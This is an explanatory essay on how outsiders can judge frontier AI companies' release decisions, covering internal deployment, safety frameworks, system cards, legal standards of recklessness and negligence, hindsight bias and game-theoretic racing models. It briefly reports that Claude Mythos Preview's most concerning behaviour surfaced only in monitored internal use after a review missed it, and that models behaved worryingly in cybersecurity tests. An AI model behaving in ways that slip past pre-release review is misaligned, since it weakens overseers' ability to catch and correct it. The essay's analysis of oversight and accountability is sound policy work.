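# Competitive pressure, good intentions and how to judge an AI company's release decisions from outside

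## What outsiders can see of a release decision

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at one year behind the best. Before such a company gives any outsider access to a new model, its leaders must decide when to release it, who can use it and which safeguards to apply. This is the release decision, and companies make it often. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

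Release decisions raise two questions, one about cause and one about proof. The first is whether competition can lead a well-meaning company to produce unsafe results. The second is whether anyone outside the company can call a release reckless (in law, roughly, that somebody knowingly ran a serious and unjustified risk) without knowing how the company reasoned. Answering the first does not settle the second, because a particular release could be sensible even if competition pushed every developer to hurry.

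### How a model reaches the public

The first stage is training, in which the developer feeds the model very large quantities of text and other data, then uses post-training to turn the raw model into a usable assistant. Outsiders learn little about this stage. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for openness and found that training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclose least about.

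Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Staff measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with a biological weapon, and watch how it behaves when it has a chance to deceive. The developer also builds a product around the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A system may include a filter that blocks harmful requests, so tests of the bare model and the finished product can give quite different results. Readers of published scores need to know which one the developer tested.

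Before a company releases a model, its employees start using it in their own work, a stage the industry calls internal deployment. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), this exclusive use can be temporary or permanent. The developer may then give limited access to vetted customers or partners, and finally open the model to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, follows much the same order, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy them, and the developer cannot take them back.

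Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available to staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. In April, the company held back general release but gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could use the model to secure software. On 9 June, it launched a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to everybody, with safeguards that hand some queries to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned the safeguards conservatively to release "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

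Criticism of "the release" of a model like Mythos Preview has to specify which decision it means. The February decision to let staff use the model was arguably as consequential as the later ones, and outsiders learned of it from documents Anthropic published afterwards. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the security think tank IST, highlights Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use after the review, which had missed it.

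Internal deployment is the stage outsiders know least about. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that formal governance of internal deployment decisions may be largely absent. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report what the internal model can do, how staff use it, what protections apply and who oversees it.

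A developer may also never release a model to the public. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected developers to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. At least one developer has since released such a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter writer's reading of OpenAI's documentation, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

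### What developers publish about safety

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of ability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic commits, for example, to filters that detect dangerous requests, limits on access and tighter security if a model reaches its threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

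Frameworks help outsiders judge a release because they record in advance what the company considered prudent. But the company writes its own framework and can change it, although laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on the idea. Anthropic (2026) describes its own policy as voluntary. The original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3, on 24 February 2026. It argued that if it slowed down and others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

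Anthropic is openly saying that its competitors' speed affects how much it gives up by being cautious. Williams and Freund, researchers at the policy institute GovAI, agree that this problem is real. They think the change to Anthropic's framework makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but this troubles them less than it does others, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old promise was also weaker than many readers believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors were not matching them.

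A system card (or model card) covers a particular release, whereas a framework sets rules for models in general. The developer publishes the card with the model to describe tests, risks and safeguards. Cards can be long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "Preparedness", the company's assessment of severe dangers, starts on page 71. Cards also contain bad news. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from unintended model behaviour as low, up from very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, tested as an agent without the finished product's extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

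Admissions like these make it hard to dismiss system cards as advertising. Their weakness is that the developer chooses most of the tests and writes up the results, usually without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. A model can also score well on a test because it has already seen the questions, and no company in Wan and colleagues' sample adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

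Most cards also leave out why the company went ahead with the release. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports with version 3 of its policy and promised to publish one every three to six months. They are meant to give an overall assessment of risk and the reasons for proceeding. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions in such a structured way. But Anthropic decides what to remove before publication, and the contents list of its first report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted".

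In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer examine the model. Anthropic reported that findings by METR, an AI testing organisation, were consistent with its own assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. There is good reason to value this work, since Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

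According to the same paper, outside evaluation was still narrow at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when these evaluators tested, what they examined and whether they published. They mostly tested models and seldom looked at how a company makes its decisions. An outside test can show that a model does something dangerous, but it will rarely show whether the chief executive knew.

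### What stays inside the company

Companies' average score on the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from a harder test, since Wan and colleagues rewrote many of their indicators and added new companies. But they also found companies that had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all in a middle group that averaged 36.

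Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosing information privately rather than to the public. A regulator may soon know far more about a release than a customer or a journalist does. Some of this secrecy has a good purpose. Brundage and colleagues note that developers withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to build a weapon, because publishing them could help that person. But confidentiality also protects the company from scrutiny, and it is hard to tell from outside which purpose it serves.

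Disagreement among staff is especially hard to observe. Anthropic lists an emergency alert system, a general forum and an anonymous line for suspected breaches of its safety policy as channels for employees' safety concerns. These protect the employee and keep the concern inside the company. The public learns of it only if someone discloses it, as happened with the complaints in 2025 about shortened testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which adopts the motto "trust but verify", recommends legal protection for whistleblowers for similar reasons.

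| Subject | Usually visible | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Launch dates, sometimes the start of internal use | Internal deadlines, and when leaders made up their minds |
| Tests | Results in the system card | Full results, and tests that staff dropped or cut short |
| Promises | The safety framework and its revisions | How staff read the unclear passages |
| People | Public statements and resignations | Dissent through internal channels |
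| Reasons | The official explanation | What staff told the leaders, and the options they rejected |
| Incidents | Cases that the company or a victim disclosed | Near misses and undisclosed cases |

Even a precise public fact can reveal little about motive. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, the same day it opened Mythos Preview to its staff. The timing is public, but it cannot show whether the two events were connected. More generally, a charge of recklessness depends on what particular people knew and did, and most of what outsiders can see is about the model.

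### Intention, incentive, decision and outcome

Arguments about AI companies often go wrong by treating intentions, incentives, decisions and outcomes as the same thing. Suppose a careful driver is late with a delivery. She intends no harm, but her employer docks her pay for late parcels, which gives her an incentive to hurry. She overtakes just before a blind bend, which is a bad decision whatever happens next. Nothing is coming the other way, so the outcome is fine and she arrives on time.

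None of these facts establishes the others. Her good intentions did not make the overtaking safe. Many drivers under the same pay rule would have waited, so the rule does not prove that she overtook. Her safe arrival is only weak evidence that she drove well, because most bad overtaking ends without a crash.

Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which an AI developer that competes on capability, speed and market position also judges whether its own product is too dangerous to sell. This conflict gives outsiders grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show how the company made a particular release decision. Nor do a chief executive's speeches about safety, which are at most evidence of intention.

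Outcomes mislead in a subtler way, because they bring information the company didn't have when it made the decision. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it still rated the risk from unintended model behaviour as very low. In August it raised that estimate to low, after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests, according to its public summaries (Anthropic, 2026). A fair judgement of the June decision depends on what Anthropic knew then and whether a reasonable effort would have turned up the same problems.

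Judging a release from outside then takes six steps:

1. Choose the charge, and say which release decision it concerns.
2. Estimate the competitive pressure on the company and what such pressure usually does.
3. Gather the public evidence and grade its reliability.
4. Work out what the evidence, and any silence, supports.
5. Test the company's best defence.
6. State a verdict and how confident it is.

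## Choosing between charges of recklessness, negligence and bad luck

Lawyers sort careless conduct into grades that are also useful for judging a release decision outside court. Calling a release reckless involves a claim about what people at the company knew. A release is negligent if they fell short of reasonable care, whether or not they noticed the danger. It can also end badly through bad luck, even though nobody did anything wrong. The choice between these charges comes first because they require very different evidence.

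### What recklessness requires

The standard American definition of recklessness comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have copied in part. Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and in doing so deviates grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. A corporation counts as a person where relevant. A criminal trial applies the definition to a particular offence, such as manslaughter, while outsiders judging a release use only its description of the state of mind.

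Awareness is the hardest of the definition's four elements to establish. Somebody must have recognised the risk and gone ahead anyway, and in a company of thousands it is unclear whose recognition counts. That person need not have been certain of causing harm. Someone who is practically certain acts "knowingly", which is a graver charge. Companies' own documents often prove awareness of a type of danger. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which reported in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model had reached that point. OpenAI therefore knew about the danger in general. But to call a particular release reckless, a critic needs something more specific, for instance that somebody knew the filter for such requests had failed its tests. The public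 learns such facts through leaks, whistleblowers and lawsuits, if at all.

The risk must also be substantial, but the Code sets no percentage. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law modelled on the Code, acknowledges that a precise threshold is impossible. The Code refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, which seems to let severity make up for low probability. A 1% chance of killing thousands of people is surely substantial, even though a 1% chance of scratching a car is trivial. Outsiders can roughly estimate the risk from system cards and outside tests, though two careful people's estimates might differ by a factor of ten.

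Whether the risk was justified depends on what the company stood to achieve and what else it could have done. Outsiders can see many of a model's benefits and some of the alternatives. For example, Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to selected organisations first shows that a staged release was a practical option in 2026. But outsiders can rarely see how much harm a delay would have done, or which safer plans the leaders turned down.

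To judge whether a company's conduct was a gross deviation, outsiders can compare it with other developers' tests, the company's own safety framework and the advice of independent experts. But the Code measures the deviation in light of the circumstances known to the person, so outsiders who don't know what the leaders knew have a weaker case here too. Calling a deviation gross also takes a value judgement that evidence can't settle, as the Code's drafters admitted in 1955 in comments that the Hawaii State Legislature quotes. They thought any statement of the final test would beg the question, and that a jury has to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation.

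So public evidence can support much of a charge of recklessness but may not show that the company was aware of the risk. The lawsuits against OpenAI show what kind of evidence might. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that the company's chief executive moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to beat Google by a day, cut months of planned safety testing to a week and personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health. A rushed timetable would suggest negligence. Proof that the chief executive overruled worried staff would help to establish awareness, but the family would also have to show that the staff were worried about this kind of harm.

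### Negligence and the everyday word "reckless"

The Code defines negligence almost as it defines recklessness, but without requiring awareness of the risk. A person is criminally negligent if he should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and his failure to notice it is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Civil courts, which mostly award compensation, require only an ordinary failure to take reasonable care. Hawaii uses both standards, because its legislature added a lesser homicide offence based on "simple negligence". From here on, "negligence" means the civil kind.

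The difference between negligence and recklessness matters most when a company skips a test, because it can then truthfully say it never knew what the test would have found. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can even encourage companies to skip tests, because the results create a record of what the company knew, and American courts can add punitive damages for reckless indifference to other people's rights. The Code limits this excuse a little by treating people as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe otherwise. Leaders who strongly suspected a fault and cancelled the test to avoid confirming it might therefore count as knowing about it. If the possibility never occurred to them, they would not, but they could still be negligent if a reasonable developer would have run the test.

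In ordinary speech "reckless" means roughly "far too risky" or "far too fast", which is vaguer than the strict sense of knowing about a risk and going ahead anyway. The loose use is fine, but people arguing about AI companies tend to confuse the two meanings. A critic shows that a release was dangerous and hurried, which supports only the loose charge, and readers come away believing that the leaders knew of the danger and went ahead regardless. Charging negligence is safer unless there is specific evidence of what somebody knew.

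### Where motives count

A person can be reckless or negligent without wanting to cause harm. The Code has a separate category, "purposely", for people who consciously aim to do so. Like the careful driver at the blind bend, a chief executive can mean well and still take an unjustified risk. Sincere concern may strengthen a case for recklessness, because a leader who has written essays about a danger can hardly claim to have been unaware of it.

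Purpose counts in deciding whether a risk was justified. The drafters' example is a surgeon who performs an operation that he knows is very likely to kill the patient, but who reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. He consciously takes an enormous risk, but he is not reckless. He is excused because the operation is the patient's best chance and he has reasonable grounds for thinking so, not because he is kind.

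A developer can make a similar argument for giving a model with strong hacking abilities to people who defend software before attackers get a similar one. The argument works less well for a general release. The surgeon's patient carries the risk, receives the benefit and normally agrees to the operation, whereas most people a dangerous model might hurt never agreed to the risk. A company that wants to keep a careful developer at the front also has to explain how releasing the model when it did served that aim, and why waiting a few more weeks would have defeated it. Its most likely answer, that a rival would have released anyway, needs separate testing.

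### Putting numbers on reasonable care

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the sinking of a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. A tug's crew had handled her mooring lines badly, but her attendant had also been away for 21 hours, and he could have called for help in time. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Learned Hand, the judge, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

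B < P × L

He held that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours.

For a release decision, the right-hand side should be the expected loss that the precaution would remove, because no precaution removes all of it. Suppose that three more weeks of testing would cost a developer $30 million, and that the harm it fears would cost $10 billion. If the tests and the resulting fixes would cut the chance of that harm from 1% to 0.5%, they would save an average of 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, so skipping them is negligent. Skipping them is not negligent if they would cut the chance by less than 0.3 percentage points, because they would then save less than the $30 million they cost.

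Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can tell 0.2 points of risk from 0.5 for an event that has never happened. The formula therefore seldom settles a case by itself, but it shows where people disagree. A critic who thinks the harm would cost $50 billion has to argue only that the extra tests would have removed 0.06 points of risk. A defender of the release who accepts both money figures has to argue that the tests would have found almost nothing, which outsiders can partly check against what similar tests found in other models.

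The formula also leaves out the cost of delay to customers, which could exceed the company's own $30 million for a model that helps doctors diagnose illness. It counts every dollar equally, whoever loses it, although most of the people who would suffer the $10 billion harm are not the people who save the $30 million. Because it uses averages, it treats a certain loss of $50 million the same as a one-in-200 chance of losing $10 billion, although society could easily absorb the first and might struggle with the second. Courts also usually apply it to one precaution at a time, so a developer could satisfy it by taking every precaution worth its cost and still release something too dangerous to release.

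### When the whole industry does the same

The developer might reply that its rivals test for no longer than it does. Hand dealt with this defence fifteen years before the *Anna C* case. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale rose off the New Jersey coast, and two of the barges sank. With working radios, the tugs would have picked up the storm warnings and sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Petersen's *The T.J. Hooper*, a summary of the case for law students, notes that four other tugs in the area had them, heard the warnings and anchored safely.

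In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs' owner liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he thought a whole trade can be slow to adopt new devices and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. His reasoning has extra force in a race, because if competition pushes every developer to test less, testing less becomes the industry's custom, and a defence based on custom would excuse it.

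Courts still treat industry custom as evidence. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed a fairly small set of reported American decisions to see how courts use technical standards and industry practice. Following a standard almost never decided the case in the defendant's favour, and departing from one was rarely enough for the defendant to lose. They expect courts to be especially wary of AI standards, which are being written before the industry has settled engineering norms or much experience of accidents.

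van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, put more weight on departures, which they say courts generally treat as strong evidence of negligence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue on similar grounds that voluntary guidelines, such as the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, could already carry legal weight. These views differ mainly in emphasis. A developer that tests less than its rivals has something to explain, and one that tests as much as they do has shown only that it isn't the worst.

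### Carelessness in releasing at all

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence should be the main form of civil liability for AI models. Negligence law already applies to anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury. It can therefore cover a model used only inside the company, or weights that the company stored carelessly and somebody stole. The rules for defective products probably don't cover those cases, because the company never sold or distributed anything. In some cases he would also let a jury infer negligence from a model's plainly faulty behaviour.

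Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, thinks negligence law fails in the cases that matter most. Courts look for a missed precaution, he argues, but some dangerous behaviour emerges in ways that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so there may be no precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be the careless act. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes a British judge's remark in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. He found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim over dangerous misbehaviour by pleading that the misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers he studied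 said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan seems right that negligence can cover the decision to release, but that charge is hard to prove from outside. The critic has to weigh the model's total risk against its total benefit, and both are much harder to estimate than the value of three more weeks of testing.

Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model law of this type. It would apply when a frontier model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, bases much of its case on how hard it is for victims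 to get evidence. It argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see" because companies make the important choices internally. Anyone judging a release from outside has the same problem.

Ramakrishnan objects that a strictly liable developer would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit, so it would hold back useful abilities. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a digital wallet. Few people would want to make the developer pay for the theft. The institute's high thresholds would exclude such a case, so the objection is weaker against its proposal than against strict liability in general.

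He also argues that strict liability works badly when a company could go bankrupt. In his example, a developer worth $5 billion might cause a $200 billion catastrophe:

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

Under the Hand formula, even the comprehensive programme is worth its cost, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and removes a further $800 million of expected loss. But the company can lose no more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, moving from the basic to the advanced programme would cost it an extra $40 million and save it only $25 million, so it would stay with the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives it a reason to do more, since greater care improves its chance of paying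 nothing.

This helps less than he suggests. With the basic programme, the company's expected liability is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. Spending another $40 million to avoid that liability makes sense if a jury would probably accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. Spending another $190 million on the comprehensive programme would not make sense, whatever the jury thought. On his own figures, neither rule would give a company that looked only at expected costs a reason to buy the protection that the Hand formula requires.

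Strict liability also does little to settle whether a release was blameworthy. Under the institute's law, a court could order a developer to pay without finding that anyone had behaved badly. That may be a good way to share losses, but supporting it doesn't show that any particular release was negligent, let alone reckless.

### Judging by what people could know at the time

Fault becomes harder to judge fairly once something has gone wrong. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. One group read no ending, while each of the others read one of the four endings presented as true. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a chance of about 34% on average, compared with 57% among those who read that the British had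 won. Fischhoff then asked other people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

This is hindsight bias, and it distorts the P in Hand's formula. After a catastrophe, people judge that the danger was more likely, and extra tests more valuable, than anyone had reason to think beforehand.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) found that people tend to make the mistake of rating a decision higher when it turns out well, even when they know the odds. In the first of its five studies, 20 American students rated medical decisions, including one about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The doctor went ahead. On a scale from 30 (clearly correct) to −30 (clearly wrong), students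 tended to rate such decisions higher when told that the patient had survived than when told that he had died. They had all the relevant information the doctor had, and the risk was 8% either way. The sample was small, but the later studies found the same tendency, including with gambles for money. Students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

Both experiments support judging any release, like that of Fable 5, by what people knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts do something similar with technical standards, where it matters whether a standard reflects the knowledge of the time. A company can't use ignorance it chose as an excuse. Anyone judging a release should date every piece of evidence and set aside anything that came after the release, unless it helps show what an earlier test would have found.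 It also helps to ask whether the verdict would be the same if nothing had gone wrong.

In the earlier example, a developer might skip three weeks of testing that would have cut the risk by only 0.2 points, and then the $10 billion harm happens. On those numbers, the developer had bad luck. Another developer might skip tests that would have cut it by 0.5 points and cause no harm. That developer was negligent, but with no injured person to sue, a civil court would probably never hear the case.

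## How much pressure competition creates, according to models of racing

In the earlier example, three more weeks of testing cost the developer $30 million. If a rival would also take $500 million of its business in those weeks, waiting costs the company $530 million. It would then skip tests that prevent $50 million of expected harm, even if it gave that harm the same weight as its own losses. The cost to society is still close to $30 million, because the rival gains most of what the company loses. So even people who sincerely want to be careful can find that more testing would cost their company far too much.

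Researchers estimate how strong this effect is by modeling simplified races with equations and working out what each competitor would do. The results help an outsider see which conditions put a company at a disadvantage if it holds back, though they can't show what happened inside a particular company. Some of those conditions are public.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

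c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

The maximum capability, μ, sets how much capability matters compared with caution. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, which matters little if capabilities range up to 10 but a great deal if they range up to 0.5.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how bad it considers a rival's success. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

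Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In their simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI is safe with probability s and a safe win pays e more than a rival's safe win does. The expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
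2. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

The team keeps cutting as long as the gain exceeds the cost. They are equal when

s = μ/(e × n)

This is the safety level whenever μ is less than e × n. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

With μ = 1, two teams that have e = 1 choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams choose s = 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. Two teams with e = 0.5 choose complete safety, so there is no disaster.

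Teams that know more take bigger risks. Suppose each of two teams with e = 1 knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. Each team's best choice of safety is then s = x/2 (in general, x/(en − e + 1)). The team with the higher x wins. The winner's x is two thirds on average, so its safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is two thirds.

If both capabilities are public, the leader knows how far ahead it is. Its rival can overtake it only if the rival's safety level is lower than the leader's by more than that lead. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that still makes overtaking unattractive to the rival. With e = 1, that safety level equals the lead, which averages one third between two teams, so the chance of disaster is again two thirds.

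At μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The zero in the last row applies only when the teams don't know how capable they are. Frontier developers test their own AI models and read their rivals' published scores, so the last two columns match their situation more closely. But nobody can measure e or μ for a real company, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts.

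The models are more useful for the direction of each effect than for its size. Danger rises with enmity between teams and falls as capability matters more to who wins. It also usually rises with the number of teams, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, extra teams make it more likely that the winner is a strong team that had no need to take risks.

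### What good intentions change

In this model, no team is malicious and no outcome is worse for any team than a disaster, but the teams still cut back on safety. If the equations are even roughly right, wanting to avoid a disaster is not enough to make a competitor careful, and being content for somebody else to win helps much more.

A company that sees itself as the responsible one may have more reason to cut safety. If its leaders believe that a rival would hand powerful AI to a dictator, they will see the rival's technical success as terrible, so their e is high. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but the reasoning also applies to a single team. A higher e increases what the team gains by cutting safety without changing what it loses.

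Leaders might instead fear that the rival is careless. *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't include teams with mistaken beliefs, but its rules can be applied to one. Suppose two teams with μ = 1 don't know their capabilities. One has e = 0, so it only wants the first AI to be safe, whoever builds it. If this team believes its rival's safety level is 0.2, it would expect to win only 2% of the time by choosing complete safety. Its best choice is about 0.53, which by its own estimate gives a 27% chance of a safe outcome, compared with 22% under complete safety.

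But if the well-meaning team is wrong about its rival, which actually takes every precaution, it has created a 40% chance of disaster where there would have been none.

AI company leaders' statements about their competitors may be better evidence of competitive pressure than their statements about safety. Anthropic cited less responsible rivals when it dropped its pause commitment. Whether fear of such rivals justified a particular release depends on how well founded the fear was.

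### Two reasons to hurry

Armstrong and colleagues left time out of their model of the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds it and separates two reasons why a company might go too fast.

Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. Danger grows with capability and with the speed of progress. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company is usually better prepared when it reaches each stage. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

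One more month of delay lowers the danger by some amount. A racing company accepts the extra month only if that reduction is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience for future profits. Gan sets r at 0.25%. A single authority that set one speed for everybody would accept a month's delay for a reduction of just r.

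The first part, N × r, comes from the shared hazard, the danger that one company's speed creates largely for others. A company that causes a catastrophe wipes out three businesses but counts only the loss of its own, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75% a month, before it will wait.

The rest comes from the contest for commercial leadership. The winner's prize is a share π of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. Gan uses π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The contest then adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5% a month. Like the $500 million of customers, the prize is real money to each company but only moves between companies within the industry.

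Altogether a racing company wants the danger to fall by about 8.3% before it accepts another month, 33 times as much as the common authority would. Gan's results show how much difference this makes:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
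| One common rule on speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The two forces multiply each other, and either one alone produces a far less intense race than both together. If each company counted the full danger of its own research but still competed for the prize, research would drop to 3.1% and the chance of catastrophe to 33%.

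These inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing companies would spend 50% on research. These figures are therefore assumptions, and the model's results are its comparisons of racing with other arrangements. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, and on average the shared hazard matters more than the contest.

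Gan also cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would push companies past 50%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can therefore accept that companies race but doubt Gan's explanation of why.

One company's restraint helps the public, though much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the 0.06% level, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. But Gan's formulas imply that the company would finish about four years after its rivals, and that its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to around 1%.

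Gan then asks what safety audits would do, thinking of a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Audits might make companies spend more on safety research, but they don't reduce what a company gains by arriving a month earlier. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies in the model would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. Audits would then reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 54% without slowing anyone down. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

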